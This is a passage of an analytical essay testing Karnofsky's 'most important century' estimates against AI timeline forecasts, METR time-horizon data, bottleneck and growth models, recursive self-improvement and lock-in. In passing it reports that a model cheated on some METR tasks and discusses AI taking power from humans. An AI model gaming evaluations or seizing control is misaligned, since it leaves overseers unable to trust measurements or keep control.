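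About three-quarters of that error, on a log scale, came from algorithms, which improved about threefold a year when Cotra had expected 1.3-fold. She had warned that she spent less time on this input than on any other. Her main source was a study of image recognition, in which the computing needed to match a 2012 program halved every 16 months, or 1.7-fold progress a year. She lowered this rate because nobody can directly optimise the training of a transformative model before one exists. Her adjustment accounts for about a third of the error in algorithmic progress. The rest arose because the study's rate was itself too low, since matching an old program is an easy task on which few gains remained.

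Cotra's model also used a single value for each growth rate instead of a range. It therefore included great uncertainty about how much computation transformative AI would require, but almost none about the speed of progress toward that amount. As a result, it gave less than a 10% chance that transformative AI would arrive as early as many forecasters now expect.

In 2025 John Crox put newer figures into a later model by Tom Davidson, another Open Philanthropy researcher. This model adds AI's own contribution to AI research. The new figures moved the date for automating the whole economy from about 2040 to about 2030. The faster growth rates, which Astral Codex Ten credits for the change, brought the date forward only to late 2034 on their own. The rest of the change came from Crox's estimate that the AI of 2024 could already do 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, which he admitted was hard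 to ground in data.

Yudkowsky criticised Cotra's forecast on different grounds, arguing that if existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first. No such replacement has appeared, and forecasts have instead moved earlier because effective compute grew faster than Cotra assumed. Astral Codex Ten still considers Yudkowsky's case for a date before 2050 basically sound. Karnofsky never asked for much precision from the forecast. In Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard but still finds the method useful.

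### A forecast that ignores how AI works

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson 2021) tries to forecast AGI using as little information about AI as possible. It defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Its 20% probability of AGI by 2100 is the figure used earlier to lower Karnofsky's minimums to 10% and 5%.

The method extends a rule that Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed in the eighteenth century. If all we know is that the sun has risen on each of the past n days, the rule gives a chance of 1/(n + 2) that it will fail to rise tomorrow. A more general version gives 1/(n + N), where 1/N is the chance of the event on the first trial.

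For AGI, each year of research without success counts as a trial. Research began in 1956, so there had been 64 failures by the end of 2020. Under the general rule, the chance of at least one success in the next m years is m ÷ (n + N + m − 1), which gives:

| Assumed chance in the first year | AGI by 2036 | AGI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace's rule) | 20% | 55% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% | 33% |
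| 1 in 300 | 4% | 18% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5% | 7% |

These figures count only calendar years as trials. Epoch AI notes that Davidson also used two other definitions of a trial, which count researchers' time and computing. His best guesses for the probability of arrival, with the ranges Karnofsky gives, were 8% by 2036 (1–18%), 13% by 2060 (3–25%) and 20% by 2100 (5–35%).

The result is less sensitive to the starting date than one might expect. If yearly effort doubles every 20 years, the next 20 years will contain about as much effort as all previous history, whether that history began in 1956 or with the first cities. The starting date would matter more if every year counted equally, because another 80 years would add little to 10,000 years of trying.

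The assumed chance of success in the first trial matters much more, for 2100 as well as for 2036. In the table, lowering it from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 cuts the probabilities in both columns by a factor of about five. A few more years of failure would hardly help to settle which value is right. With a first-year chance of 1 in 300, six more years without AGI lower the chance of AGI by 2100 from 18% to 17%.

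Davidson deliberately ignored what AI systems can do and how fast they are improving, so his 20% is a starting point that such evidence should change, and the gap between it and Cotra's 78% isn't a disagreement about dates. Using 20% as a final estimate would be strange in 2026, when that evidence is much stronger than in 2021.

### Surveys and the wording of the question

Karnofsky reads the survey of AI researchers as giving about a 20% chance of "human-level machine intelligence" by 2036, 50% by 2060 and 70% by 2100. He takes this to be at least as capable as PASTA, so the chance of PASTA by each date should, if anything, be a little higher.

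In a 2016 survey, Katja Grace and colleagues asked most respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2061. The other respondents were asked when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, and their combined answers didn't reach a 50% chance until 2138.

An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that could do every task could do every occupation, and the date given for occupations should be no later than the date given for tasks. Yet asking about occupations instead of tasks moved the date 77 years later. It also lowered the probability by 2100 from about 70% to below 50%, a larger fall than most errors about the speed of progress could cause. Perhaps people asked about occupations thought of surgeons and teachers, while people asked about tasks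 thought of what they had recently seen computers do. Whatever the reason, the respondents can't have had a settled view of the date.

### Extrapolating the length of tasks

More recent forecasts rely less on comparisons with the brain and more on what AI systems can do. METR measures a system's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR found that the 50% horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, but about every 196 days since 2019.

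A forecaster who thinks transformative AI requires a particular horizon can count the doublings that remain. Going from 16 hours to 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, takes seven doublings, or 1.7 years at the faster rate and 3.7 years at the slower one. A one-month horizon would take 0.8 or 1.8 years. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) put month-long tasks four years away, using a doubling time of 170 days and a stricter success rate of 80%. With a doubling time of 89 days, the same number of doublings would take about two years.

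The current horizon is also uncertain. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it estimated a horizon of anywhere from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. The two figures are 4.6 doublings apart, or 1.1 years at the faster rate and 2.5 at the slower. METR doesn't consider these figures robust, and had already warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

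These errors are all small compared with the 74 years left in the century. The extrapolated arrival date would fall after 2100 only if the trend slowed drastically or if no time horizon on METR's tasks, however long, amounted to transformative AI. The second is a real possibility because METR mostly tests well-specified software tasks. A system could finish a year-long programming project and still be poor at deciding which project was worth doing.

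### The growth curve in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes a future in which AI begins to automate its own development within two years. It was accompanied by Lifland and Jurkovic's timelines forecast. One of the forecast's two methods started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, meaning that AI could complete tasks that take people 15 minutes with 80% reliability, and a doubling time of 4.5 months. It then estimated when the horizon would be long enough for a superhuman coder. Lifland put the required horizon at ten years, and Jurkovic put it at a month and a half.

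They gave a little over 40% probability to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The doublings then take 4.5, 4.05, 3.65 months and so on, and infinitely many of them take only 45 months in total (4.5 ÷ 0.1). The horizon therefore becomes infinite in less than four years, so it meets any requirement by then, whatever its starting value.

On this curve, the large difference between Lifland's and Jurkovic's requirements has little effect:

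| Required 80% horizon | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months of work | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years of work | 73 months | 37 months |

Changing the 10% speedup per doubling moves the arrival date far more than changing the requirement does. If each doubling took only 5% less time than the last, the horizon would become infinite after 90 months. At 15%, it would take 30 months. Yet the original model gave no uncertainty range for the 10%.

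A computational physicist who checked the code in 2025 made this his central objection. One reader had reset the starting horizon to 15 billionths of a second, and the model's most common date for a superhuman coder was still 2026, although its median moved to 2035. The physicist also fitted a different accelerating curve to METR's 11 data points. It matched them about as well as the original, but predicted a horizon of a few months in 2030, where the original predicted an infinite one. When he ran the model backwards, it implied that AI research was already moving 66% faster than in 2022, but Jurkovic put the benefit from AI tools at 3% to 30%.

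Lifland and Kokotajlo paid the critic $500 for the mistakes he had found and withdrew one of their arguments for acceleration. They conceded that a graph they had circulated did not represent the model well and that their choice of curve was "fairly arbitrary". But they still thought acceleration was plausible, because moving from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks seemed much easier than moving from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks. They also said that even without built-in acceleration, the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 was more than 10% in their model.

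The physicist was right that 11 data points cannot show which curve is correct, but they cannot rule out acceleration either, so the range of near-term dates should be wide. Lifland's median for AGI moved from 2031 to 2033 that July after corrections to the model. The dispute matters much less for whether transformative AI arrives by 2100, since even with a constant doubling time of 196 days, AI would reach the ten-year requirement in about nine years.

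### The 2026 updates

The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), from the group behind *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project, again moved its forecast dates earlier. Its milestone is an "automated coder", AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

The forecasters had previously assumed that the horizon doubled every 5.5 months. Kokotajlo now used 4 months and Lifland 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That cut removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new rate, while his median moved by about eighteen months. The faster doubling time takes 1.5 months off each remaining doubling, so over ten doublings it shortens the wait by 15 months, more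 than twice as much as the lower requirement does.

Part of the difference between the two men does not come from their inputs. According to AI Futures Project, Lifland guesses that the largest difference outside the model is "a pure vibes-level difference" about how soon coding agents will get there.

Nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs, which is partly why the group preferred a different method in its August 2026 update. That method uses "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the method extrapolates uplift minus 1. AI Futures Project gives Kokotajlo's median inputs as an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months and a requirement of 20. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Changing one input at a time gives:

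| Change to Kokotajlo's inputs | Months until an automated coder |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| The requirement is 32, as in the group's full model | 25 |
| The doubling time is 3.6 months | 15 |
| Today's uplift is 4 | 13 |
| Today's uplift is 1.04 | 44 |

The last two rows come from real measurements. Anthropic's staff estimated in an April survey that AI made them about four times faster, while a METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2. Both figures are probably biased. Kokotajlo's group suspects that the staff overestimate the benefit, and METR thinks its own figure is too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. With this method, the largest uncertainty is how much AI speeds up work today, which better studies could reduce.

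The group's forecasts changed little in August. As another check, it compared events with the scenario it had published in 2025 and found that progress had been about 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. An automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace, or in early 2028 at 60%.

Some of the forecasters also allowed for the model being wrong. Lifland had done this in 2025, when he gave a median of 2030 for a superhuman coder although the model's estimate was December 2028, and he now thinks 2030 looks better. Brendan Halstead, who joined them for the August update, thought the model was overconfident, so he cut its 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%, and its chance of nearly 90% by January 2035 to 80%.

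A much larger panel expects a longer wait. In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that its panel of experts gave a median 80% chance that AGI will exist before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median date was 2050, and the median among superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, was 2047. The experts' figures therefore imply roughly a 40% chance (half of 80%) of AGI by 2050.

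Some of the twenty-year gap would remain even if the two groups agreed about the pace of progress, because they were forecasting different things. The institute's AGI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that isn't mainly physical, while an automated coder only has to replace programmers. AI Futures Project also assumes that nobody slows AI down.

### What a ten-year error does to the probability by 2100

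If a forecaster expects transformative AI ten years too early, her probability for 2100 should be the one she now gives for 2090. Karnofsky's estimates rise from 50% by 2060 to 67% by 2100. If they rise steadily, his figure for 2090 is 63%, so a ten-year delay would lower his estimate for 2100 by 4 percentage points. It would also lower his minimum for the first sense of the claim from 33% to 31%. The same delay would reduce his estimate for 2060 from 50% to about 33%, and his estimate for 2036 from 10% to almost zero.

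Shifting Cotra's forecast also changes the probability of transformative AI by nearer dates more than by later ones. A ten-year delay lowers her probability before 2050 from 47% to about 28%, but her probability before 2100 only from 78% to 72%. When she moved her median earlier in 2022, from about 2050 to about 2040, her probability by 2036 rose from 15% to 35%, while her probability by 2050 rose only from 50% to 60%.

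The probability of transformative AI by 2100 would have even less room to change. Crox's corrections to Davidson's model suggest that the median of Cotra's forecast might now be around 2030, a date by which she originally gave transformative AI an 8% chance. But faster progress could not raise her probability for 2100 above 90%, which is 1.15 times the original.

The probability of transformative AI by 2100 depends mostly on whether the current approach to AI can produce it. Suppose it arrives well before 2100 if the current approach is enough, and that Davidson's 20% is a fair guess for whatever replaces that approach if it isn't. A 58% chance that the current approach is enough then gives Karnofsky's 2/3, a 75% chance gives 80%, and an 88% chance gives 90%. Each extra 10 points of confidence in the approach adds 8 points to the total, regardless of when before 2100 transformative AI arrives.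 Evidence of fast progress still matters, because a method that keeps working over many orders of magnitude is less likely to stop just short of transformative AI.

A different date could still change the later links, since Karnofsky's 50% for the next step averages over early and late arrivals.

Replacing Karnofsky's 2/3 with the Forecasting Research Institute's 80% would raise his two minimums to 40% and 20%, as the biological anchors figure did. But the 80% is for AGI as the institute defines it, which is different from transformative AI. AI could transform science while remaining worse than a good lawyer or novelist, so transformative AI might arrive first. AGI might also arrive first, because the institute's definition excludes work that is mainly physical, and an AI that outperformed every office professional might still need people to build and run its experiments. The 50% for the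 next step would therefore need adjusting too, as it did with Davidson's 20%.

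## Whether nearly complete automation is enough for explosive growth

Transformative AI could arrive this century and still leave humans in charge, if it speeds up science less than Karnofsky expects. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Karnofsky considers this expectation the weakest part of his series. He thinks a radically unfamiliar future would follow if AI could do literally everything that scientific and technological progress requires. But AI might manage only 99% of it, and the remaining 1% could hold back everything else. For example, AI might need people to run the experiments it proposes, or it might be able to run them itself but not get permission from regulators.

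The same doubt applies to the forecasts behind his first estimate. The machines described in the survey of AI researchers should be capable enough, but Karnofsky suspects that some respondents pictured slightly weaker ones, which would have a much smaller effect. Like the chance of a slowdown, this doubt should lower only one of his estimates. If there is a 25% chance that the AI in these forecasts would leave a serious bottleneck and so would not displace humans, his minimum for the first sense falls from 33% to 25%.

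Karnofsky replies that AI may only need to completely automate a small set of activities: developing ever more efficient computers, solar panels, mining and manufacturing robots, and space probes that build more computers in space. Each of these would help to produce the others, so energy, materials and computing power could grow explosively.

A shorter list leaves fewer places for a bottleneck. If each necessary task had an independent 1% chance of being one that could not be automated, the chance of at least one such task would be 63% with 100 tasks and 18% with 20. But each item on Karnofsky's list involves many tasks. For example, mining robots need testing in real mines, and new chips need factories that take years to build. Karnofsky admits he has not shown how AI could automate each activity without people or slow experiments becoming bottlenecks, but he expects further work to support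 him.

### The limit that a bottleneck sets

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI can do all but one day of the work. Even if AI does its part instantly, the project still takes a day, so it goes at most 100 times faster. In general, if AI cannot speed up a share s of the original working time but speeds up the rest k-fold, the whole project goes 1/(s + (1 − s)/k) times faster. As k grows, this approaches 1/s.

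| Share of time AI cannot speed up | AI does the rest 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9x | 91x | 1,000x |
| 1% | 9.2x | 50x | 100x |
| 10% | 5.3x | 9.2x | 10x |
| 50% | 1.8x | 2.0x | 2x |

By this formula, 99% automation would be more than enough for Karnofsky's purposes. A hundredfold speed-up would fit a century of research into a year, and even a tenfold one would fit it into a decade. But 99% of the tasks may take up much less than 99% of the time. If a drug needs two years of laboratory work and six years of clinical trials, making the laboratory work instant speeds up the whole process by only a third. Companies could produce more drugs per year by running many more trials at once, but this does not help when each experiment depends on the result of the last.

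The limit of 1/s also assumes that people move to the work that AI can't do. Suppose 100 researchers each spend 1% of their time approving results, and AI takes over everything else. If all 100 switch to approving results full time, they can approve 100 times as many. If 99 of them leave, the one who remains can approve only as many as the whole group did before, so research doesn't speed up. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how automation would affect the economy, has one version in which displaced workers move smoothly to the remaining tasks and another in which they leave the labour force for good.

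### Substitution between AI and human work

The limit depends on whether more of one kind of work can make up for less of another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which describes how readily producers switch between inputs when relative prices change. Left and right shoes have an elasticity of zero, since extra left shoes are useless on their own, while two brands of petrol have a very high elasticity.

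Growth models often combine AI work X and human work H in this form:

Y = [(1 − s)X^ρ + sH^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here Y is output, X and H both start at 1, and s is the share of costs that initially goes to human work. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so X^ρ shrinks towards zero as AI work becomes unlimited. Output then cannot rise above s^(1/ρ) times its starting level unless people do more work:

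| Initial share of human work | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 | σ = 1 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.6x | 100x | 1,000,000x | no limit |
| 10% | 2.2x | 10x | 1,000x | no limit |
| 50% | 1.3x | 2x | 8x | no limit |

The column for an elasticity of 0.5 matches the simple formula. With an elasticity of 0.25, even a 1% share of human work keeps the gain below fivefold, which is a problem for Karnofsky's argument. With an elasticity of 0.75, a 10% share would allow a thousandfold gain.

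When the elasticity is below 1, the bottleneck also takes a growing share of spending. If human work starts at 10% of costs and σ is 0.25, a tenfold increase in AI work raises human work's share to 99%. A task's share of costs before automation is therefore a poor guide to how much it will matter afterward.

### Bottlenecks in software development

Programmers have used AI more than almost anyone, so their work offers the best early evidence on bottlenecks. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Using every generation of tools, up to agents that work on their own, had these combined effects:

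| Stage of production | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3x |
| Commits (saved batches of related changes) | 2.8x |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | 1.5x |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3x |

The gains shrink at each stage, as they would if people had to review and combine what AI wrote. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort that follows it. They also looked at four app marketplaces, where the number of new apps had generally risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need longer to find them.

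An elasticity of 0.25 would be a serious problem for Karnofsky's argument if it held for science as a whole and did not change. But the estimate comes from the first few years of these tools, when companies had had little time to reorganise around them. It also counts releases, so it misses any increase in what each release does.

One company's experience suggests that AI can take over a bottleneck too. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software firm whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests as before the announcement, but some of that increase may have had other causes. The main estimate of AI's effect, which came from comparing developers with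 others at the firm in the same month, was a 1.46-fold increase. Two stricter methods gave average increases of only 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero, though He and colleagues think those methods understate gains that build up with use.

The firm's pull requests grew 3.1-fold while its pool of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The firm responded mainly by letting AI do more of the reviewing. The share of pull requests that got an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes afterward, though that is a coarse test of quality and faults may take longer to appear. If the automated reviews are good enough, the shortage of human reviewers matters much less, because a low elasticity between AI and human work limits growth only as long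 as people have to do the human part.

### Explosive growth in the whole economy

Economists who study explosive growth usually define it as growth in world output of more than 30% a year. At 30% a year, the economy would double every 2.6 years, compared with every 23 years at 3%. Davidson's 2021 report found that explosive growth depends on whether AI lets capital replace labour effectively. If it does, it would restore the feedback loop between resources and ideas that Karnofsky describes. Davidson tentatively gave explosive growth this century a 30% chance, provided that sufficiently advanced AI is developed, according to Erdil and Besiroglu's *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023).

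Erdil and Besiroglu give a condition for this feedback to accelerate growth. In their model, output is A × K^β, where A is the level of technology and K is capital, including AI workers as well as machines, since companies can build both. β is the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1%. Ideas get harder to find as technology advances, so a 1% rise in research spending raises A by only λ/φ percent in the long run. Growth accelerates if λ/φ + β is greater than 1.

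They take 0.32 as the value of λ/φ for the American economy, so β has to be above 0.68. Suppose an economy doubles both its capital and its research spending. Technology improves by a factor of 2^0.32, or 1.25. If β is 1, the extra capital doubles output, and the better technology brings the total to 2.5 times the original. The economy can then more than double its investment in the next round. If β is 0.5, output rises to only 1.77 times the original, and growth slows.

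If land and other inputs in fixed supply received 10% of income, β would be about 0.9, which seems to meet the condition easily. But β stays constant only if the elasticity of substitution between these fixed inputs and all other inputs is 1. With an elasticity of 0.5, the fixed inputs' share of income would pass 32% once the other inputs had grown about fourfold, and growth would stop accelerating. With an elasticity of 0.9, this would not happen until the other inputs had grown more than 400,000-fold. The disagreement about explosive growth is therefore largely about an elasticity that nobody can yet measure in an economy with AI workers.

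Erdil and Besiroglu also show that growth could exceed 30% a year without any new ideas if AI workers were cheap enough to build. If the hardware for one AI worker cost $15,000, the economy would need to save about 20% of its income to grow that fast. They reach that cost by combining the 2023 price of computing with Carlsmith's estimate that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If an AI worker needed ten times as much computing, the economy would have to save all its income. If the price of computing halved every two and a half years, it would take about eight years to make up for a tenfold error, and more than 40 to make up for the gap between Carlsmith's estimate and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's figure of at least 10²⁰ operations. An error in the estimate of the brain's computing power would therefore affect both the biological anchors forecast of when transformative AI arrives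 and the estimate of how fast the economy grows afterward.

After considering nine counterarguments, Erdil and Besiroglu estimate about a 50% chance that widespread automation will happen and lead to explosive growth by 2100. They take regulation seriously, but think that blocking growth would generally require lasting cooperation between countries. Their estimate includes the chance that automation happens, while Davidson's 30% is the chance of explosive growth assuming advanced AI is developed. If widespread automation is as likely as Karnofsky thinks transformative AI is, at 2/3, then Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate implies about a 75% chance of explosive growth once automation happens.

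*GATE* calculates investment, automation and growth from its users' assumptions, rather than giving a single probability. Users choose how strongly AI and human work complement each other and how much computing full automation requires. The model also includes limits such as energy and the cost of expanding production quickly. But its list of tasks never changes, so it cannot show what would happen if automation created new work that only people could do.

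### Feedback within AI research

AI research might be the small set of activities that Karnofsky's reply needs, because its product is better AI. Suppose that one doubling of software capability allows AI to do enough extra research to produce r further doublings. Those lead to r² more, then r³, and so on. If r is below 1, the total is 1/(1 − r) doublings:

| r | Total doublings | Total improvement |
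|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 4x |
| 0.8 | 5 | 32x |
| 0.9 | 10 | about 1,000x |
| 0.95 | 20 | about 1,000,000x |
| 1 or more | no limit in the model | no limit in the model |

An error in r matters far more when r is close to 1. Raising r from 0.5 to 0.55 adds about a fifth of a doubling, raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 adds ten doublings, and raising it from 0.95 to 1 removes the limit.

It could take years to notice which side of the threshold AI research is on. Suppose software capability doubles in the first year, with no increase in human effort or computing. If each later doubling takes 7% less time than the one before, ten doublings take about 7.5 years and infinitely many take less than 15. If each takes 7% more time, ten doublings take about 14 years and twenty take over 40. After two or three years, the two cases would look similar. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026)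 likewise concludes that AI could cross the threshold before anyone sees progress accelerate, and that progress can be rapid without crossing it.

In 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that the feedback could be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns once AI does all AI research. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden treat the result as depending on several quantities, including r, how much AI speeds up research at first, and how far software is from its limits. Even with r above 1, progress would slow as software approached those limits.

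One way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) assumes that both grow threefold a year, which gives a ratio of 1. But the estimates of algorithmic progress it lists range from 1.5-fold to 10-fold a year. With growth rates measured in logs and research effort still growing threefold, the ratio ranges from 0.4 to 2.1. The ratio equals r only if AI does all the research and doubling software efficiency doubles research effort. Even then, these estimates would not show whether r is above or below 1.

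AI does not yet do all the research, so Cunningham and colleagues also calculate how much it would have to help for the feedback to sustain itself. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Their figures imply that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the score. With their ratio of 1, the feedback sustains itself if those 4.5 points also double research effort, or raise it by about 15% per point.

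The best AI models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Cunningham and colleagues assume that AI had little effect on engineers' productivity at the start of that period. The fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in April would then be 9% per point, which is below the threshold. Reaching 15% per point would have required a nearly twelvefold gain.

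Multiplying the ratio by the effort gained from each doubling gives the strength of the whole loop, which has to exceed 1. The result depends heavily on which published figures one uses:

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Effort needed per point | Strength if AI makes staff 4x as productive | Strength if 2x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 42% | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 3x | 15% | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 3.5x | 13% | 0.6 | 0.3 |
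| 10x | 7% | 1.2 | 0.6 |

The twofold figure is the top of the range that technical workers gave in a METR survey. Only the most favourable combination crosses the threshold, and it is probably too favourable. The staff probably overestimated, and the fourfold gain applies only to people's work, while AI companies also spend heavily on computing for experiments. Research effort may also now be growing much faster than threefold, which would lower the ratio. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

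But an average over 16 points can hide a recent increase. If AI made engineers 1.5 times as productive after the first eight points and four times as productive after all 16, the rate over the last eight would be 12% per point. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a substantial acceleration.

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that AI had not produced a sustained doubling of its pace of progress. If its staff are right that AI makes them four times as fast at the work it helps with, the bottleneck formula implies that at least a third of their original working time gets no speed-up. Otherwise, their estimate is too high. Both explanations suggest that the feedback is still fairly weak, but they don't show how strong it will be when AI can do more of the work.

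Even if the loop crosses the threshold, it might not stay above it. Training an AI involves many processes, and AI may improve some much faster than others. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of code that already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency, so its efficiency can only double. If the total computing needed is the sum of what two processes use, perfecting one leaves the other as the bottleneck, and progress slows after a spurt. Experiments could cause the same problem, since in 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing for work other than final training runs. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have reduced the computing that experiments and training runs need. If that continues, this bottleneck would shrink as AI improved.

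### The effect on Karnofsky's second estimate

A self-sustaining acceleration in AI research might not spread to the rest of science. Cunningham and colleagues think it is more likely to begin in areas where computers can quickly check the results, such as programming and mathematics. An AI could become extremely good at improving its own algorithms but remain mediocre at work that depends on scarce data or slow experiments. Karnofsky's reply also requires progress in robots, energy and manufacturing, so evidence that r is above 1 would support it but not establish it.

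Explosive growth and the end of human control could also happen without each other. People could own and direct an economy that grew by 30% a year, and AI could take power in an economy that grew more slowly. Suppose that humans lose their central role in 75% of worlds where transformative AI brings explosive growth, and in 20% of worlds where it does not. The chance of Karnofsky's second step is then 36% if we use Davidson's 30% chance of explosive growth, and 61% if we use the 75% chance implied by Erdil and Besiroglu.

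With Karnofsky's 2/3 probability of transformative AI, the first sense of the claim has a probability of 24% in one case and 41% in the other. If his 50% probability for the last step still holds, the second sense is half as likely in each case. The two cases differ by 17 percentage points for the first sense, far more than the 2 points by which a ten-year delay in transformative AI would lower his minimum.

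## Whether the outcome would last, and whether a later century could matter more

Karnofsky's last estimate is a 50% chance that whatever replaces humans will be able to create a stable civilization across the galaxy. No in-depth report supported this figure when he published it. In November 2021 he called his discussion of the subject "pretty hand-wavy" and named it the second weak point of his series, after the question of how complete automation has to be. The figure depends on lock-in, in which key features of society, such as who rules or which ideologies dominate, become fixed indefinitely, perhaps for billions of years.

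### Why societies have always changed

Many emperors and dictators would have liked to keep their societies unchanged forever, but all of them failed. Karnofsky asks why they failed and which of those causes advanced technology could remove.

Rulers die, and a lot changes when power passes to their children or allies. Whole populations die too, and each generation brings different values. Digital people would not have to age, and they could quickly fill whatever space and computing power they had, which would leave little room for newcomers. Governments have never been able to watch everyone, but whoever controlled the server running a virtual world could monitor everything in it and make copies of themselves to enforce the rules. Droughts and shortages would matter less to digital people, who would need few resources. Most modern governments want to improve things rather than freeze them,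 but improvements may run out, and then a government would have less reason to keep its options open.

Karnofsky adds competition between societies, a cause that technology seems less likely to remove. A government with complete control at home can still face an attack from outside.

That makes six causes of change, and a government that wants to make every feature of its society permanent has to be free of nearly all of them. If each had an independent 90% chance of disappearing, the chance of losing all six would be 53%. But a society that runs on computers would weaken most of them together, with competition the most likely exception, so the chance of losing all six could be much closer to 90%.

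### How error correction could preserve an institution

Even if the large causes of change were removed, small accidents would add up over billions of years. Karnofsky's answer is digital error correction, which means keeping several copies of anything important and using them to undo any change. He relies on informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel, who argued that the method could achieve extreme stability.

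Suppose a society stores copies of its constitution in several places. Each copy has a 1% chance of being corrupted in a given year, and at the end of each year a computer restores any copy that differs from the majority. A single copy would probably be corrupted within a century. With 11 copies, the chance that a majority are corrupted in the same year at least once in a billion years is about 36%. With 21 copies, it is about 1 in 30 million.

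These figures assume that the copies fail independently. Error correction protects very well against random damage but poorly against something that corrupts every copy at once, such as a flaw in the program that compares them. If there is also a one-in-a-million chance each year of such an event, the constitution has only an even chance of lasting 700,000 years, however many copies there are.

Preserving a text isn't enough to keep a society stable, because courts can change what a constitution means without altering a word. Something must also keep applying the text in the same way. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and lock-in* (2022) that AGI would make it technically possible to preserve detailed specifications of many different values far into the future, and to build institutions that would very probably pursue those values competently for at least millions of years, and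 plausibly trillions.

Both claims are about what would be possible. They support Karnofsky's third estimate as he worded it, since he asks whether the new main force will be *able* to create a stable civilization, but they don't show that anyone would choose to. Finnveden and colleagues say that parts of their report began as an unfinished report that Riedel wrote while at Open Philanthropy, so theirs is largely a more careful version of the argument Karnofsky was already using, not independent support for it.

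In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, a 2025 essay for Forethought, MacAskill argues that this century's choices could have lasting effects even if humanity was never going to go extinct. His reasons include AGI-based institutions, people's growing power to design the beings who come after them, and the possibility that settlements around other stars will be easy to defend.

### Competition, and Hanson's objection

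The economist Robin Hanson criticised Karnofsky's argument on his blog, Overcoming Bias. As Karnofsky describes the objection, rival societies would go on attacking each other, or negotiating under the threat of attack, and this would keep the world changing. Karnofsky accepts that competition might last. He gives three ways in which it might not:

- Whoever first builds AI that automates science could quickly gain the equivalent of several centuries' lead, even if their rivals were only a few months behind, and so end up in control of the Earth.
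- The major powers might see that coming and agree to divide up the galaxy, perhaps with some means of enforcing the agreement.
- Settlements in space might turn out to be much easier to defend than to attack.

Any one of these might be enough, but all three could depend on the same circumstances, so the list can make a permanent peace seem more likely than it is. The first also depends on the previous step of the chain, because a lead of a few months becomes a lead of centuries only if progress is explosive. If slow experiments or human approval hold research back, a rival who is a few months behind may catch up. Karnofsky's 50% for stability should therefore be lower in worlds where humans lose control gradually.

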